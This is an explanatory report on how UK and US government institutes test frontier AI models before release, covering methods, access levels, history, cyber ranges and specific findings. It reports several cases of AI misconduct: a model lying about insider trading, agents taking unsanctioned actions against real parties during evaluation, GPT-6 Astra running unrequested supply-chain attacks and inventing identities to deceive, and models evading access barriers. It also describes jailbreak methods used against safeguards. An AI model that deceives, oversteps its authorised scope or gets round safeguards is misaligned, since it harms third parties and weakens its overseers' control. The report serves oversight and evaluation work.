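# Government pre-deployment testing of AI systems and its place beside industry, academic and other government testing

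## What is government pre-deployment testing, and who else tests AI models?

In government pre-deployment testing, a public body examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the public can use it. Most of the models tested are frontier models, general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Testers check, for instance, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, and how well the safeguards set by its developer (the company that trains the model and decides on its release) stop a user from getting that help. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department do most of the publicly reported testing. The US centre has had three names in three years, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026. In both countries, developers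 have submitted their models voluntarily.

Government pre-deployment tests produce information, which the developer and the government may use or ignore. They do not certify that a model is safe. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published by the UK AI Safety Institute before it became the UK AI Security Institute, states that the institute's goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'", that it is not responsible for release decisions, and that its work is a secondary check. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives as the reason that the science is still too young for anyone to offer confident assurances of safety.

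### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a user can make it do. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. For the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK AI Safety Institute examined how a set of language models (systems that take in and produce text) had performed on 101 microbiology questions, and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Correct answers to exam questions don't show that a model could help someone grow a pathogen, so the institute also planned "human uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with a model's help to what they can do with existing tools such as web search.

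Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. A safeguard test is an attempt to get past them. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting techniques. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled attackers could use them. In some cases, the safeguards failed to trigger even when users made no attempt to get past them.

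In a behaviour test, evaluators observe what a model does when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had a model manage the share portfolio of an invented company and told it that insider trading is illegal. The model then received messages about looming bankruptcy, to put it under pressure, and an insider tip from a "colleague". It traded on the tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information. The institute warned against drawing conclusions from this one constructed scenario about how often such behaviour would occur in real use. The models in all these examples date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores do not apply to current systems.

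A capability test can show that a model can do a task, but not that it can't. A failure shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and computing time the tester used. Someone with better elicitation, the craft of bringing out a model's full capability, might succeed next month. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats this inability to set an upper bound on capability as a fundamental limit of current methods, and concludes that evaluations should not be the main means of ensuring safety. UK AISI doesn't dispute the limit, and wrote in *Early lessons* that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker might reach. When British ministers presented a later report on the institute's findings, in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest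 picture yet*, they also stressed that the results came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risk.

### What "before deployment" means

After a developer trains a frontier model, staff use it inside the company, often as an agent, meaning that software around the model lets it run programs, browse the web and take other actions with little human supervision. The developer may then release the model to selected customers before releasing it to the public. Pre-deployment testing covers any testing before the public release, so a test can count as pre-deployment even if some customers already have the model.

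An AI agent can cause harm before its public release. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Commerce Department's testing centre, issued guidance on how to respond when an agent gets out of control during training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set.

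Such incidents have already happened. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. The victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Australian government's Medicare portal. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The developers reported the 30 or so cases themselves, and the article is an opinion piece by a security company executive whose own tally of more than 80 is hard to check.

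A government that tests a model only in the last weeks before its public release therefore misses some of the danger. The UK AI Security Institute has described an approach it would consider more sophisticated, in which a model is tested at intervals throughout its life. The first test might come during training, if the model overtakes the best existing systems. Others would follow after release, whenever the developer adds something significant such as web search, or when outsiders discover a new way around the safeguards, which can make a model more dangerous even if the model itself hasn't changed.

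### Four kinds of tester

Developers test their own models. They know the models best and can start earliest, but they also have the most to gain from a reassuring result. Private evaluators are outside companies and nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test models or review a developer's evidence. In an embedded assessment, they do this from inside the developer's company. Academics mostly study models that are already on the market, and much of what they contribute is methods that other testers can reuse. Public bodies include the British and American centres, as well as defence, energy and intelligence agencies, which can use secret knowledge about weapons and attackers to design tests.

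The work of these groups overlaps, and a finding credited to government may rely heavily on people outside it. The UK institute ran the safeguard test described above jointly with a private company, and Apollo carried out the trading experiment that the institute showed to ministers at the summit. The institute also used newer models to repeat a published academic study by Bianchi and colleagues on stereotypes in AI-generated images, and found that the bias persisted.

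In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies build up their own internal evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators as well. The same article contains part of an answer, which is that developers can limit the access of the evaluators they invite, or do without their evaluations altogether. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a government or other third party can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest and choose for itself which risks to examine. A public body that tests under a voluntary agreement also depends on the developer's goodwill for access, but it has the advantage that the developer doesn't pay it or decide what it tests.

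### How much of the model a tester sees

Two testers with the same questions can reach different conclusions because one of them has seen more of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

- With black-box access, testers put questions to the model through an interface and read the answers.
- Grey-box access opens up part of the machinery. Testers might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next word, or some of the activity inside the network. They can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on data of their own choosing.
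- White-box access gives testers all of that internal activity, along with the gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output.

When evaluators can test only the public version of a model, its safeguards may hide some of its capabilities. If the model doesn't answer a question about toxins, for example, it may lack the knowledge or may have been trained to refuse. Access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, can help evaluators tell which. Limits on the number of queries may also leave them with too few results for sound statistics.

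For this reason the UK institute asks for more than early access to the finished model. Its requests in *Early lessons* include a "helpful only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch other safeguards on and off. These versions don't fit neatly into the three levels, since a tester can learn a lot from one through an ordinary black-box interface. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements, says that developers "frequently" give American testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, so they may not always do so.

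Besides access to the model, the UK institute also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's staff who know the system best, an account of the safeguards planned for release, and the results of the developer's own evaluations, which it would use to calibrate its tests. It keeps its own methods confidential and would like guarantees that developers will not log its test sessions, because a developer that knew the questions in advance could train a model to pass.

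### From Bletchley to the agreements of 2026

The political starting point for government pre-deployment testing was a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. On its second day, ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after deployment. China was not among the governments in that session's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Under the statement, developers remained responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments accepted an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", without explicitly promising to carry them out themselves. The UK government still presented the outcome as a move away from companies alone determining the safety of their models.

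Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the summit. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers. In a 2024 post on its first published results, the institute said it had already tested one frontier model before deployment. It later said it had tested 16 models in its first year, including some that were already available to the public.

The US AI Safety Institute was set up within NIST as a result of an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. Its first agreements with developers came on 29 August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements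 to the companies.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the renamed AI Security Institute at a conference in Munich on 14 February. The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as saying that the institute's work would not change, but it also announces a new team on criminal misuse and rules out any focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new remit therefore excluded some of the institute's earlier work. In a study of bias reported a year earlier, the institute had found that a language model recommended a diplomatic career to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the time, but to one with the same interests and less affluent parents only 13% of the time.

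On 3 June 2025 the American institute became CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations", but it kept voluntary agreements with developers and told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess foreign adversaries' systems. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026) said the core function had stayed largely the same, and the tasks set out in the statement support that view.

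New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part, although its list of five leaves out Meta, which had been at Bletchley. CAISI reported at the same time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The number of true pre-deployment tests could be much lower, because NIST gave no breakdown and used the figure straight after a sentence that covers post-deployment assessments and other research as well as tests before release.

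In June 2026, US Executive Order 14409 set up what Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls a voluntary regime for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. A separate order on 29 September directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026). By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of June 2025 almost word for word. In November, however, AP reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

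## How does a government test of an unreleased model run?

A government test starts with an agreement between the developer and a public testing institute. After such agreements were made in August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. The two institutes published long technical reports on that test and on a joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Both models are long out of date, but the reports let outsiders follow the procedure step by step.

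### The agreement

The American centre's agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST. NIST's announcement gives no minimum period of access and no rules on who may publish the results. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can leave out a model. Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model from British testers before its release in 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company said it was working to expand access.

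The developer hands over a product that its competitors haven't seen, and the testers want to keep their questions secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on data from an outside evaluation. This finding covers outside evaluators in general, and government institutes may get better terms.

### Choosing the risks

Testers decide which harms to look for before they write any questions. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute said it chose the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and favoured areas where government had special expertise and others weren't already working. Its list at the time included chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on people and society, agents that might escape human oversight, and the strength of safeguards.

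Staff then work backwards from a harm to something they can measure. If they are worried about an attack on a power grid, they ask which skills an attacker would need and which of those a model might supply. They also consider who the attacker would be. To test whether a model could help a beginner, testers should write prompts as a beginner would, and the institute suggested taking them directly from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. The institute also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others.

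Some capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon, are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a harmless task that needs similar skills and ask experts whether it is a fair substitute. In October 2024, the institute described a long-term ambition to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold.

### Receiving the model

Testers often receive a different version of the model from the one the public gets. The developer may have removed safeguards for the test, or the model may be unfinished. The o1 model that the institutes received in 2024 lacked some of the protections planned for the public version, and it had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) adapted their own software to help the model recover from such errors. They warned that a version better optimised for tools might score higher, and made no claims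 about any other version.

Outside testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, and recent government tests have been shorter than that. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods stated in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests:

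| Model and release date | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 8 days, from 13 November | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 3 working days | One week |

UK AISI used a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 to study whether the model would act against its users' intentions, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second version two days later. It gave no formal assessment, because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

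These periods are short by the UK AI Security Institute's own standards. In 2024 it planned three tiers of testing. Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the results are worrying, staff move on to standard tests, which add manual work and some expert red-teaming and take another one to two weeks. The most thorough tests can take several weeks. The institute called the tiers a work in progress, and it may have become faster since. On the 2024 schedule, three working days would be enough to run the light tests but not to check and write up the results.

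Testing with deeper access would take even longer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* estimates that experimental tests with full access to a model's internal workings would probably take more than 20 business days, close to the 30-day access window in US Executive Order 14409.

### Setting up the test

Most of the difficult tests treat the model as an agent. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the process in their technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with reasoning and a command to run. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual machine, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model solves the task or runs out of steps. The tools include a command line, Python and,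 for cyber tasks, Ghidra, a program for working out what compiled software does.

To avoid underrating the model, the institutes first ran it on practice tasks, read the results by hand, and changed prompts and tools where something had gone wrong. In trial runs on biology questions, for instance, US staff looked for common errors in the agent's commands and adjusted the tools to prevent them. The institutes then ran the full test. With o1, problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, made more fixes and ran everything again.

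Testers keep practice tasks separate from the real ones because they could otherwise tune their software to the exact test questions and overstate what the model can do. They can also raise a model's performance by training it further on the subject, changing how random its answers are, or giving it more attempts and computing time.

### Automated tasks and human experts

The quickest tests are sets of questions. A computer can easily mark multiple-choice answers. For open-ended questions, the British institute has another language model grade the answers against a marking guide written by experts, and checks those grades against ones given by human markers.

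Both institutes test cyber skills with capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a string of characters, the "flag", in a computer system, and the model has to find a way in and retrieve it. Software can score the attempt by checking whether the model submitted the right string. UK AISI usually tells the model very little. One example prompt gave only the address where the flag was hidden and asked the model to find it. Fifteen of the institute's 47 challenges in 2024 came from a public competition. The other 32 were private, which made them less likely to be in the model's training data.

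Human experts look for things that automated scores miss. When a model failed a task in the Sonnet test, a British tester could give it a hint, such as a description of the security flaw, and see whether it could then exploit the flaw. The tester could also step in partway through, correct the model's next move and let it continue. Both methods showed how much help the model would need from a person. In the o1 test, experts from the NSA and CISA read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

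Expert red-teamers may also start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can get. The UK AI Security Institute warned that this red-teaming covers fewer areas than automated testing and that experts usually try each scenario only once. Human uplift studies take even longer, so they are hard to fit into a week of access.

### Comparing the results

Testers run the same tasks on older models to find out whether the new one adds anything to what people can already use. They also compare its scores with human scores. For biology, the 2024 tests used scores that the creators of a public question set had collected from experts with PhD-level training.

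Human comparisons for cyber tasks are rougher. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, UK AISI describes timing human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main set and asking experts to estimate the rest. It uses these times to calculate how long a task a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes when the model could use 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. The figures for the newest models were much less certain because those models had solved nearly all of the longest tasks.

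The number of attempts also affects the score. In the o1 test, US AISI gave each model ten attempts at every cyber challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a reasonable rule for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. o1 solved 45% of the challenges by this measure, compared with an average of about 35% on a single attempt.

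### Reporting to the developer and the public

In both 2024 tests, the institutes shared their initial findings with the developer before the model's release. Developers can use such findings to strengthen safeguards against particular attacks, but neither report describes what Anthropic or OpenAI changed as a result.

The institutes made their Claude 3.5 Sonnet results public four weeks after the model's release, and their o1 results 13 days after release. UK AISI withheld its biology findings both times. The developers' own documents added little. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet took place and that METR also assessed the model. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions the institutes' tests of "a version of" o1 but omits their results.

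By 2026 UK AISI was publishing shorter posts, each on one kind of risk. In April, for instance, it published one on whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research and another on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who wants the full test results for one model may therefore have to combine several posts, and may still not find all of them.

### The joint tests of 2024

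US AISI and UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. They tested o1 in the first three. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. The main scores below come from their overviews and technical reports, including *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

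| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber challenges, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber challenges, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
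| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

"Non-expert" here means someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a software engineer. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in the field. In the scores for improving machine-learning models, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the greatest improvement people had achieved.

Neither model performed much better than models already on the market. The clearest exception was o1, which solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had solved. Small gaps in the table may be noise. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the British apprentice-level challenges in its own test, but 46% a few weeks later, when UK AISI used it as a comparison model for o1. The set had 14 tasks the first time and 13 the second.

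For biology, US AISI used a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Sonnet did worse than human experts on questions about cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. With software tools, it did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences. Tools also helped o1 most on sequence questions. US AISI did not ask directly about biological weapons in the Sonnet test, so the scores give only indirect evidence about that danger.

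US AISI tested Sonnet's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past them, and in most cases Sonnet answered requests it should have refused. UK AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that a developer may have other protections that they had not tested.

The reports describe the time available only as "a limited period". US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the British team couldn't assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had. Most of the team's cyber tasks were at the two easiest levels, and none required the skills of a government hacking team. The institutes also spent much less on each model than hiring people for the same tasks would have cost, so a determined user with a larger budget might have got better performance from either model.

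### A simulated attack on a company network

By 2026 models had become too good at many of these challenges, and UK AISI was also testing them on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In the range called "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company's network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, it must explore the network, break into machines, steal login details and move from one machine to another. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

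*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI scores a run. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the model's score is the share of steps it completes. The model can use up to 100 million tokens. When the record of its work becomes too long, the model's own summary replaces the earlier parts and the run continues. The testers' software signals to the model whether it has completed the whole task, but gives no sign of partial progress. UK AISI repeats the run, usually ten times for recent models, and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs in which the model completed all 32.

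In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its skill with industrial equipment remained unclear.

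In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. With only ten runs each, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before, so it was probably better. This version had the same name as the one tested in April, and a government that tested only one version of each model could have missed the change.

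The three tests took place at different points in the release process:

- UK AISI describes its first test of Mythos Preview as pre-deployment testing. It published the results after Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April.
- The newer version of Mythos Preview also went to Anthropic's partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so it may already have been in limited use when UK AISI tested it.
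- OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on UK AISI's tests of its cyber safeguards, which suggests that the institute had the model before its public release. UK AISI's May post doesn't say whether the runs on the range also came before the release.

Neither of UK AISI's posts on the two Mythos Preview versions gives the length of its access.

A finished run shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it a way in. The range has no security staff to stop the attack, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The scores may understate the model's ability, because they were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. In May 2026 the institute was building new ranges and adding active defences, partly because the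 best models had begun to finish the existing ones.

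## What does government testing find that other testers do not?

Governments have five possible advantages over other testers. Some of their staff know secrets about weapons and attacks, so they can recognise a dangerous answer that an outsider would miss. They have secure buildings and computers where they can use those secrets in tests. They don't sell AI models, so a bad result costs them no revenue. They can see unreleased models from competing developers and compare them. They can also take findings straight to ministers, or to the agencies that help companies and public services defend themselves.

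These advantages matter little if the developer already knew what the government found, if a private evaluator with the same access would have found it too, or if nobody acted on it.

### Flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about what they had changed after government tests. The joint reports of 2024 had not included this information.

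CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked it after its release and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

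UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, testing safeguards against biological misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its rules, or training its filters further. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full set of safeguards. Its attempts also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

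Anthropic gave the US and UK governments several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Some attacks got past the filters by adding false context, and others by disguising harmful requests. Anthropic patched some of the flaws individually, but it restructured its safeguards because one universal jailbreak revealed a deeper weakness. The testers also built software that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into an effective one.

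The developers probably didn't know about most of these flaws. OpenAI described the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent as novel. Its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and the institute still reported many findings.

It is less clear that the testers had to come from government. Neither company said that classified knowledge had helped find any particular flaw. OpenAI credited CAISI's combination of skills in cybersecurity and AI agents, which private firms can also hire. Private testers also found problems in OpenAI's agents that summer. FAR.AI, a private evaluator, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. It also warned that the product's heavy reliance on monitoring the agent as it reasoned and used tools could be a single point of failure. The security company Radware found a flaw in Deep Research,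 another OpenAI agent, that could have exposed data from users' Gmail accounts. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

UK AISI had much more access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this help. A private team with the same access for the same three months might have done as well, so the governments' advantage here may have been that the companies trusted them with the access.

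The evidence for the fixes comes mainly from the companies, which have an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success. NIST (2025) endorsed their accounts of "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the two posts for details. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did the same.

### Secret knowledge about nuclear weapons

A private company can't easily test for nuclear risks by itself. Much of the relevant information is secret, so the company's staff might not be able to tell whether an answer about weapons design is correct. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

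NNSA staff red-teamed Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They used what they learned to write a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

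The NNSA and Anthropic could not show each other their best test data, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic instead generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA provided and ran the classifier on them. The NNSA then checked the results against the correct labels.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas conversations about nuclear weapons are rare in normal use. The test is therefore a poor measure of false alarms. If it used 300 prompts, for example, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations could easily make no mistakes on 80. If one real conversation in 10,000 were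 harmful, that classifier would raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful conversation.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running. Anthropic reported that the classifier worked well on real conversations but gave no accuracy figures for them.

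This is the clearest public case in which government knowledge was essential. Neither Anthropic nor a private evaluator without access to the same secrets could have written the NNSA's list. The work also led to a new safeguard, and Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic didn't reveal how much its models could have helped someone build a weapon. There may be good reasons to keep that secret, but outsiders can't tell whether the year of testing uncovered a serious danger.

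There is even less public evidence about classified testing at the Commerce Department's centre. NIST said in May 2026 that experts from across government may take part in its evaluations and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, but it gave no example of a danger those experts had identified. A government facility isn't necessarily secure. In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge.

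### A second opinion on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The opening summary of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. UK AISI tested Astra before its release and found a situation in which it behaved worse.

The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation. Earlier attempts at the challenge had failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra could either work on the challenge or use the simulated internet to attack other people's software. Nothing it did could reach a real system, because other language models generated the responses to all its actions. The tests ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity.

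GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for the attacks. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

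OpenAI reported that Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that the institute published on 28 September. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the higher figure may come from a later version of the test.

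Astra often asked for permission before it acted, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had recognised that the reply was probably automated.

Astra's behavior outside a simulation is uncertain. The model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had recognized the simulation, the results would be much less worrying. However, in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond what they were allowed to do.

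OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In one test, staff gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby test equipment that the models weren't supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, staff checked what the models did after a warning or an access barrier stopped them. Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

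Both sets of results can be right, because the tests gave models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI warned that its planted-answer test covered only two services and gave limited evidence about other tasks. UK AISI based its simulation on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software, a situation that OpenAI's published tests had not covered.

A private evaluator could probably have run the same simulation, because knowledge of the earlier incidents it relied on wasn't confined to government. Irregular, a private company that tests OpenAI's models, told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident in its own evaluations. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported on capability. The model succeeded in 59% of attempts at long cyberattack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

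Apollo Research tested Astra's behaviour for three days. In one task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo gave low rates like this little weight because its time was so limited and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. UK AISI thus owed its finding less to being a government body than to choosing a good test. It also helped that UK AISI had no product to defend. The institute titled its 28 September post "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations".

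The finding had little visible effect on the release. OpenAI knew about it when it released Astra, since it included the result in the system card, though not in the card's opening list of the most important safety points. It also added monitoring for misbehaviour whenever outside customers' Astra models use tools, but it presented this as an extension of its internal monitoring and did not link it to the institute's test.

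OpenAI acted on Astra's hacking ability before any government reported a result. In August, it paused whatever internal work with the model didn't meet its new security requirements, and announced that it would work with government agencies to test the model's capabilities.

### Comparing models from several developers

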